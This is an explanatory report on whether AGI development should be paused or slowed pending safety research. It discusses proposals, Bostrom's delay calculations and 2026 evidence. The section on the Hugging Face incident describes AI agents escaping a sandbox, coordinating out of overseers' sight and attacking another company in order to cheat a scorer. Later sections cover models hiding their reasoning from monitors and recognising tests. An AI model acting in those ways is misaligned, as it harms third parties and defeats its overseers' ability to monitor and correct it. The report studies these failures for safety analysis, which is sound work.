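# Should artificial general intelligence wait for safety research, and can its development be halted or slowed?

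## What is being proposed when people say AGI should wait?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some researchers, campaigners and, more recently, heads of AI companies argue that developers should hold off building AGI, or move towards it more slowly, until researchers know how to keep it safe. Their opponents answer that delay would sacrifice too much, or that nobody could enforce it while companies and states compete. The debate in its present form dates from about 2000, and the call for AGI to wait now covers at least five different proposals, ranging from a six-month pause to abandoning a whole line of research.

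### The terms

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines AGI as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else is narrow AI, whereas an AGI could learn chess, draft a contract and then learn an unfamiliar subject. There is no sharp line between the two, which makes laws about AGI difficult to write.

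A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Most ban proposals since 2025 name superintelligence, so a person can support such a ban without objecting to human-level AI.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) give an example of failure in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*: a machine designed to satisfy human preferences might meet that goal literally by altering people's brains so that they want whatever is easiest to supply. Safety research includes alignment, but also monitoring and understanding AI systems and preventing their misuse. For example, some safety researchers read a model's written reasoning to see whether it plans to cheat on a test.

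Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in a hundred days. Training produces a file of learned numbers, called the model weights. A thief who copies this file has the model without needing any of the training compute.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. In its full form, no human takes part. In weaker forms, people direct the research while AI writes code or runs experiments. Sotala and Yampolskiy explain why the pace of development then depends so heavily on the remaining human share of the work. If AI does its part instantly and people do a fraction *h* of the work at their usual speed, development runs 1/*h* times as fast as before. The pace only doubles when people still do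 half the work, but it is a hundred times the original when they do one per cent.

### Five proposals

| Proposal | What stops | What goes on | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short pause | Training of models above a named level | Use of existing models, work on weaker ones, safety research | A date |
| Slowdown | Nothing outright; stronger models arrive later | All development, under a limit | A decision to lift the limit |
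| Halt until stated conditions hold | Development beyond a named level | Use of existing models, work below that level, safety research | Evidence that the conditions hold |
| Permanent ban | The building of AGI or superintelligence | Use of existing models, narrow AI | Only a change in the law |
| Relinquishment | Research that could lead to AGI, in some versions also the making of faster chips | Work that does not lead there | Nothing foreseen |

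Someone who uses a chatbot at work would notice little change under most of these proposals. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that companies could stop building more powerful systems tomorrow and the public could keep using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Businesses would still find new uses for them, and researchers would still study them. The exceptions are the stronger versions of relinquishment, which extend to the hardware and knowledge that current systems depend on.

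A conditional halt can take two forms, which differ in when development stops. In the first, development stops now and resumes when somebody has shown that it is safe. In the second, which Rodriguez calls safety checkpoints, companies continue until a model shows a dangerous ability, such as great skill at hacking. They must then prove that they can control that model before they build anything stronger. Checkpoints cause little delay if the proof comes quickly. But by the time one takes effect, the dangerous model already exists and hackers could steal its weights, so some people who accept the logic of checkpoints still want to slow development earlier.

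Proposals for a slowdown usually cap training compute and raise the cap on a schedule. Rodriguez compares this to limiting a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. In early 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones after reportedly using a fraction of their compute. The people who set a cap therefore cannot know in advance how much it will slow progress.

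### From giving up the technology to a six-month pause

The first and most sweeping of the five proposals was Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as intelligent robots. He thought all three shared a capacity for self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, one robot or engineered organism can become many. He considered defensive shields and escape into space, but found them unworkable or as dangerous as the threat. He therefore proposed relinquishment, which he described as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge." His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons. He thought inspectors could verify a similar relinquishment of these technologies, but only with far more openness from industry and some loss of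 privacy.

Joy feared these technologies partly because small groups could use them without large facilities or rare materials. But frontier models, those at or near the highest capability yet reached, have turned out to need enormous numbers of specialised chips in giant data centres. As long as that remains true, a halt is easier to enforce than Joy had reason to expect.

Replies came within weeks. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) opens with a complaint that Joy had ignored earlier thinking on the subject and that his idea of relinquishment was unrealistic. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, took a middle position and accepted "fine-grained relinquishment", in which society bans particular dangerous applications but lets general work proceed.

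Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, first issued as a technical report in 2013, covers what was then a small literature. Some of the writers it covers wanted a legal ban. Weng and colleagues considered one that would last either permanently or until society had worked out how to reconcile human values with those of robots. Berglas went further and proposed outlawing more powerful processors and destroying existing ones. Wilson proposed a milder measure, a treaty under which states would regulate or temporarily prohibit research once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern".

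Sotala and Yampolskiy did not think relinquishment was viable. They knew of no general, multi-use technology that anyone had permanently given up, and saw no theoretical reason to expect that anyone would. They favoured regulation because they considered an AGI arms race one of the worst possible scenarios, but admitted that they did not know which kind of regulation would work. They also reviewed differential progress, which means putting effort into safety so that it outpaces capability. None of the five proposals quite captures this idea. On this view, the date AGI arrives matters less than the order in which safety and capability advances arrive, and speeding up safety research can improve that order, as can holding AGI back. They point out, however, that people disagree about which work advances safety and which advances capability. Some researchers they cite would even have pushed ahead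 with AGI early, while hardware was still primitive enough to keep progress gradual.

At that time mainstream academics did not regard AGI as a serious threat, and Sotala and Yampolskiy thought regulation unlikely in the near future. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which brought the subject to a mass audience. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols. The signatories said they were not calling for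 a pause on AI development in general.

No laboratory observed the pause. The letter also had a weakness, which was that it combined two proposals. It called for a six-month pause, but on the principle that developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Nothing in the letter suggests that six months would be enough for that, so a signatory could have been endorsing either a short pause or a halt with conditions. The institute's September 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions but no date. In 2026, the heads of several AI companies asked for something weaker, a voluntary slowdown.

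### Whether to wait, and whether anyone can

All of these proposals raise the questions of whether waiting is desirable and whether it is possible. People often answer one question with an argument about the other. For example, if a rival would carry on regardless, that is a reason to doubt that waiting is possible, but it doesn't show that the world is better off with AGI soon.

Joy answered yes to both questions, but Berglas's case shows that the answers can differ. He later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed anyone could restrict hardware effectively, or otherwise prevent AGI. That does not make AGI any safer. Much of the pessimism of 2026 is likewise about whether a slowdown is feasible, rather than whether it is desirable. For example, one expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that getting companies and countries to slow down could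 be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

The opposite combination is less common but coherent. Branwen, also included in the survey, argued that progress in computing depends on a small number of expensive chip factories, which governments could easily regulate and nobody could build in secret. Bryson argued that the dangers of AGI will be no worse than those of other technologies. A reader who accepts both arguments will conclude that governments could stop AGI but have no good reason to.

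Whether AGI should wait depends partly on what kind of pause is possible. If every leading company stops for a month, their relative positions stay the same, but if OpenAI stops alone, Rodriguez notes, its competitors gain about a month on it. Someone can consistently support a joint pause and oppose a unilateral one, and a survey that measures only whether people want AI to slow down will not distinguish between these views.

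### How fast things are moving in late 2026

How much progress a wait would hold back depends on how fast development is moving when the wait begins. Some independent evidence of that speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it worked with internal data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and it published its findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

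These numbers deserve some caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much on trust. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

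Even so, the finding bears on a threshold in Anthropic's own rules for "dramatic acceleration". The company would meet it if progress ran at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI was plausibly the reason. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

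If the central estimate is right, a six-month pause at Anthropic would now hold back about as much progress as a twelve-month pause would have in 2024 or 2025. A cap on the compute used for each training run would also seem less effective at slowing progress, because most of the recent acceleration has come from other sources.

Models do less well on work that calls for judgement. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which rates models by the length of task they can complete, based on how long the task takes people. In the original series, that length doubled about every four months. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, including designing new AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue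 on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed no evaluations that METR's staff considered useful and were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

People dispute how well the time horizon describes real work. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses internal data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI, and finds that models manage far shorter tasks in messy everyday research than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap grew between June and October.

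Naam's data and METR's assessment of Anthropic conflict less than they appear to. AI can double a laboratory's pace by assisting with short tasks that people choose and check, which is roughly what Anthropic's researchers described to METR. Full recursive self-improvement would require the models to choose the tasks as well. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

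## Why might AGI be dangerous to build before safety research matures?

Developers can make a modern AI system more capable without understanding why it behaves as it does, and the case for waiting starts from that fact. People who want AGI to wait reason roughly as follows:

1. AI systems can become more capable faster than people learn to understand and control them.
2. Some failures to control a very capable system would be permanent.
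3. Delaying AGI gives safety researchers time to catch up.
4. It therefore matters whether AGI or the means of controlling it arrives first, and a delay can help the means of control to arrive first.

The first two premises alone show that the order matters. The case for waiting also depends on the third, because a delay would make no difference if safety researchers could not use it. It also rests on the assumption that the delay would not cause more deaths than it prevents.

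### Bostrom on the order of inventions

Differential progress, which Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed, is the AI version of a broader principle that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He advised holding back technologies that raise existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and speeding up technologies that lower it. Suppose one laboratory is close to making a virus more contagious while another is working on a vaccine against it. Even if both succeed, the world is much safer if the vaccine comes first.

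In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom conjectured that unless research more or less stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Even if he is right, they can still influence which capability they gain first.

The same book distinguishes state risks from step risks, which helps show when delay is useful. State risks, such as an asteroid strike, build up with every year that passes. Bostrom calls creating superintelligence a step risk, because people run it once, when they make the transition, and its size depends largely on how well they have prepared. Preparation lowers the step risk, but state risks accumulate in the meantime. Bostrom even thought it better for superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, since superintelligence could help people handle nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little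 to make superintelligence safe. So his principle does not by itself imply that AGI should be delayed. That depends on how dangerous the step is and how much preparation helps.

### If anyone builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would cause human extinction. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long studied the dangers of superintelligence.

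Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to behave well does not guarantee that it will have the goals its developers intended. Developers adjust a model's weights until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they get whatever inner workings happened to produce those scores. Many different goals could lead to good behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who ate energy-rich food, but their descendants came to want the taste and invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them.

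The argument continues that a superintelligence with goals of its own would have uses for the planet's energy and materials, and that people could not stop it from taking them. Its last step is that engineers usually learn from their failures, but a method that keeps a weak AI in check may fail on one strong enough to overpower its makers, who would then have no second attempt. The book compares the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot reach for repairs after launch.

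One weakness of the comparison with evolution is that developers can test a model in unfamiliar situations, examine parts of its workings and retrain it before release, whereas natural selection included no step for checking and correcting what people wanted. How far this answers Yudkowsky and Soares depends on how much developers can learn from the tests.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. They argue that this is enough to justify a halt that might last decades, since governments impose strict rules on industries such as nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely. Although superintelligence worries them most, they want the halt to begin before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research,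 because such a system might produce a superintelligence within months or a few years.

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, acknowledge that they do not fully defend their claim that developers are off course on alignment. Much of their evidence is that developers have not solved easier problems, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden. The jailbreak example has become somewhat weaker since 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra, released in September, as significantly harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests of a related attack, where someone hides instructions in material the model reads, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. Scher and colleagues' other main example, that models cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it,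 has held up better.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models ran as agents that could take actions such as running programs. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and confined each agent to a computing environment that was supposed to have no access to the open internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got out by exploiting security flaws, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI considers this the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an attack that nobody had authorised.

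Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

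The trouble began with tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been answered correctly by any model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI stresses the agents' attempts to find solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers but expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task but then joined it, while a few reached the same judgement and refused.

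OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. According to OpenAI, one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be halted. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal system, which OpenAI repaired before restarting the tests on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

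How well the episode supports the first premise depends on why OpenAI lost control. By OpenAI's account, better practice would have helped a great deal. It had not applied its monitoring of agents' reasoning to these tests, and it says the system in use by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also says the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could cut its tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. Wijk and colleagues did not check these claims, which were outside the scope of their investigation. If the claims are right, OpenAI had the means to keep control but did not use them.

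OpenAI's findings about training fit the premise better. Its researchers reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, and found that complex cheating had become more common during the run and that training had rewarded some of it. OpenAI had reinforced behavior it was trying to remove, and learned the extent of this only after the attack.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed but thought it might be the last such warning. The incident is weak evidence for the second premise, that some failures are permanent, because OpenAI cut off the agents and quarantined the model, and engineers could repair the damage. An optimist can fairly call this ordinary trial and error, while Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that trial and error works only as long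 as people survive the errors. Bryson, who expects AGI to be no more dangerous than other technologies, in effect rejects the second premise.

OpenAI then tried to train the behaviour out. It reports that, on a test modelled on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The British government's AI Security Institute ran a somewhat different simulation, in which Astra seemed to have been given internet access by accident during a hard hacking task. OpenAI published the results: Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. So the training removed the failure that OpenAI had tested for, but a similar one still occurred when the instructions were vaguer. The institute also cautions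 that Astra often reasoned that the setting might be simulated, and that nobody yet knows how much this affected its behaviour.

### Reading a model's reasoning, and testing it

Besides training a model, developers check it mainly by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, known as its chain of thought, and by watching how it behaves in tests. Both checks became less reliable in 2026.

OpenAI reports that a monitor can learn substantially less from Astra's chain of thought than from earlier models' reasoning. Astra tends to write less, sometimes almost nothing, and more often leaves out the evidence a monitor would need. It can also do much harder tasks without writing any reasoning. OpenAI tested how well its models control what they write by asking them to reason in an odd style, such as using only lowercase letters. Among passages of similar length, Astra complied 60.9 per cent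 of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. The worry is that a model able to shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to hide something.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI's monitors do better when they can see a model's actions as well as its reasoning. In one exercise, OpenAI told the model to secretly sabotage company systems, and a sensitive monitor that could see both caught almost everything. But OpenAI concedes that if later models continue the trend, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

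OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has greater control over its reasoning. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning, and quite confident that Astra's new design is not the cause. That design, a looped Transformer, passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more of the work before it writes anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

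A model may recognise when it is being tested. Its good behaviour in the test is then weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, just as a driver's speed past a camera is weak evidence of how fast they usually drive. According to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the low rates of deception it had measured in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

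Apollo found written signs that Astra was aware of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's maximum setting, the rate was 50.6 per cent. Apollo had only three days to test Astra and concluded that the little misbehaviour it saw was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Rates of test awareness also depend heavily on the test. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 real coding tasks from its own staff, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of cases and Sol's in 2.8 per cent.

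That replay is also OpenAI's best evidence that Astra is the better-behaved model. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious misbehaviours by Astra and 73 by Sol, and the gap remained after OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had shown awareness of being tested. But OpenAI could exclude only the cases in which a model had written down that awareness, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol did. The loss of readable reasoning therefore also makes the tests less reliable.

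Rodriguez concludes that both methods have started to break down. That seems fair, though neither has failed completely. Astra may well be safer than Sol, as most of OpenAI's measurements suggest. But in this case people became less able to confirm such a judgement as capability rose, which is a problem for anyone who rejects the first premise.

### Whether safety research needs stronger models

People who make the main objection to waiting accept much of this argument but dispute its third premise, that delay gives safety researchers time they can use. For example, researchers could not study how models react to being tested until there were models that noticed they were being tested. If the important problems appear only in capable systems, researchers may spend the delay working on the wrong problems.

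How long a delay would need to be depends on how well safety research can progress without new models to study. Suppose the research needs ten more years at its present pace and AGI is four years away. A six-year delay is enough if the research keeps up that pace. If it slows to half speed during the delay, the delay has to last twelve years, and if it stops completely, no delay is long enough.

The second part of the objection is that AI can do safety research itself. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers holds alignment back, because the field has more promising ideas than people to pursue them. They had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, a small-scale version of the problem people would face with a superintelligence. The agents outperformed human researchers on this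 task.

A larger study from Anthropic, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), covers ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fault, AI agents proposed training methods and data, tried them on a model, looked at the scores and tried again. They had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. The improvements from the best methods held up when the researchers tested them on a benchmark the agents had not worked with, in long simulated conversations that probed for misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

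For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method for the same benchmarks. Their methods did worse than the agents' best ones. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the safety gap and the humans 20 per cent. The comparison was uneven because the agents could test and revise their ideas, while the humans had only one attempt. Still, the agents did no better when they started from the humans' ideas, which suggests that the lack of revision doesn't fully explain the humans' weaker results.

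The result applies only to faults that are "well-characterized", the term used in the paper's title. People had already identified each fault and built a way to measure it, so the agents had scores to improve. Nobody had a benchmark for hundreds of agents organising an attack through an improvised message board until OpenAI built one afterwards. Automated researchers could help remove such a fault once people know about it, but this study gives little reason to think they would find it first.

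*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a more worrying risk of using each generation of AI to help align the next. Even an AI that tries to help could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, because some alignment questions have no clear test of a right answer. Developers would then go ahead with the next model, wrongly confident that they had aligned it.

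Supporters of a pause have a simpler reply to the objection, which is that safety researchers would keep the existing models and could both study them and use them to do research. For example, a halt in September would not have taken away the model that did the work in Anthropic's August study. A halt might even leave researchers with a better model to study. If OpenAI had stopped at GPT-5.6 Sol, they would have had less opportunity to study how models recognize tests, but they would also have had a leading model whose reasoning was easier to read.

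This answers the claim that safety research would stop during a pause, but existing models may not contain the problems that matter most. Scher and colleagues themselves expect far tougher problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If so, researchers might never be able to study those problems directly during a pause. Building the systems to study them would be no better, because people might not recover from the first serious failure. People who expect dangerous faults to show up early, in systems that are still controllable, have much more reason to keep building.

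AI agents that can automate safety research can also advance capability research, as METR's assessment of Anthropic indicates. Automation therefore helps safety research mature before AGI is built only if it speeds up that research more than it speeds up capability work. A pause that stopped the training of stronger models but let safety work continue would help safety research gain ground, which is close to what Bostrom's principle of differential technological development recommends.

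### Whether careful practice is enough

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, challenges the first premise more directly by rejecting the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. He thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices, and that well-built AI will be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

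Amodei accepts that capability can outrun control, and he now wants developers to slow down for that reason. But he denies that capability must outrun control while careful people keep building. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that developers could not build powerful AI safely.

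The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the theory more than argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from the economic and social effects. But he does not think the present level of care will be enough for superintelligence.

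Mowshowitz is also unconvinced by what Amodei calls the Race to the Top, in which a responsible company sets an example and its rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei says this works best when the responsible company is in the lead, and admits that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even the best practices available "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think spreading them justifies drawing rivals into a race to superintelligence.

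The Hugging Face incident partly supports each of their views. If OpenAI's account is right, careful practice would probably have prevented the break-in, as Amodei's view predicts. But one of the world's leading developers was not that careful for about two months, despite warnings from its staff and systems. Astra's less readable reasoning is harder for Amodei to explain, because OpenAI says it was trying to keep the reasoning readable and still does not know why Astra gained so much control over it.

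## What would be lost by waiting?

Tens of millions of people die every year, mostly of disease and old age, and an AGI that cured the main causes of death would save many of them. Anyone who wants to delay it has to weigh those deaths against the safety gained. The result depends heavily on whether they count only people alive today or everyone who might ever live.

### Counting everyone who might ever live

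*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) calculates the loss from delay on a total utilitarian view. Total utilitarians want the universe to contain as much well-being as possible, and they value a new person's happiness as highly as an existing person's. An advanced civilisation could settle other star systems and support enormous numbers of people, so each year of delay means that fewer people ever live.

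Bostrom's estimate covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, with about 10^13 stars. He assumed that the computers around one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. Each star could then support 10^25 minds at once, and all the stars together 10^38. If a life lasts a century, a century's delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 for each second of delay in his rounding. For readers who doubt that a simulated mind would be a person, he also gave a lower estimate of more than 10^13 lives a second, based on 10 billion biological humans per star.

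Bostrom concluded from this that safety matters far more than speed, although the argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. A delay loses only a small part of the future that extinction would lose entirely. Suppose people could use the stars for a billion years. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of that future, while an extra percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth of it on average, or 10 million years. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom judged that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year halt would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one part in 100 million.

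On the total view, a halt's effect on humanity's chances of survival matters far more than its length. A halt could lower existential risk, but it could also raise it, and on this view even a tiny increase would make the halt a mistake.

Bostrom came to a different conclusion for person-affecting views, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. On these views, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of existing people, and the absence of later generations is not a further loss. Someone who holds such a view must balance safety against speed, because people alive today can benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die.

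### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, quantifies that balance. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, he assumes everyone dies at once.

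In his simplest model, people must build superintelligence now or never. If *x* is the chance of catastrophe, building it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. At exactly 97 per cent, everyone would very probably die, but the 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years would still bring the average to 42 years. Bostrom does not recommend that gamble, and he adds several complications that the simple model ignores. The limit also depends on how much life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

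The next model lets people choose when to launch. Safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, while people keep dying at the usual rate. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the starting risk, *r* is the continuous rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, the best time to launch is immediately. The table gives some of his results.

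| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A higher starting risk always favours a longer wait, but faster safety research can favour either a longer or a shorter one. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little unless the starting risk is extreme. The longest waits are favoured when research moves at an intermediate speed, because very fast research soon removes most of the danger.

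Bostrom then changes the model's assumptions about what people value. Before these changes, the best delay was 8.1 months for a starting risk of 20 per cent and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If people care 3 per cent less about each successive year, the delay grows to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries of a long life count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. Finally, if each added year matters somewhat less the longer people already expect to live, the best delay is 1.1 years. The chance of killing everyone at launch would still be 17.9 per cent, slightly higher than the chance of dying in Russian roulette, a comparison Bostrom rejects.

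He also considers what happens if safety research speeds up once researchers have an AGI to study. In one scenario, they reduce the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, then 25 per cent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. With a starting risk of 20 or 50 per cent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly, then pausing before deploying it widely. The advice depends on researchers being able to study the system safely during the pause. Yudkowsky and Soares have little reason to expect that, because they think people would get no second attempt.

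### A break-even example

Bostrom reports that 170,000 people die each day; the arithmetic that follows is this report's own. At that rate, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If AGI would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of 0.75 per cent of the people now alive. A catastrophe would kill everyone, so lowering its probability by one percentage point saves 1 per cent of them on average. A year's delay therefore saves more of the people now alive than die because of it if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10 per cent to below 9.25 per cent.

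If AGI would prevent only two-thirds of deaths, the break-even figure falls from 0.75 points to 0.5. It also falls when the starting risk of catastrophe is high, because some of the people AGI could have cured would die in the catastrophe instead. If that risk is 20 per cent, the figure falls from 0.75 points to about 0.6.

The calculation counts every death equally, however many years the person loses. If AGI would give each person who dies this year only ten more years, while a catastrophe would take 40 years from the average person, the break-even figure measured in years of life is about 0.2 percentage points. Bostrom's case for speed is much stronger because he expects AGI to give both old and young people centuries of life.

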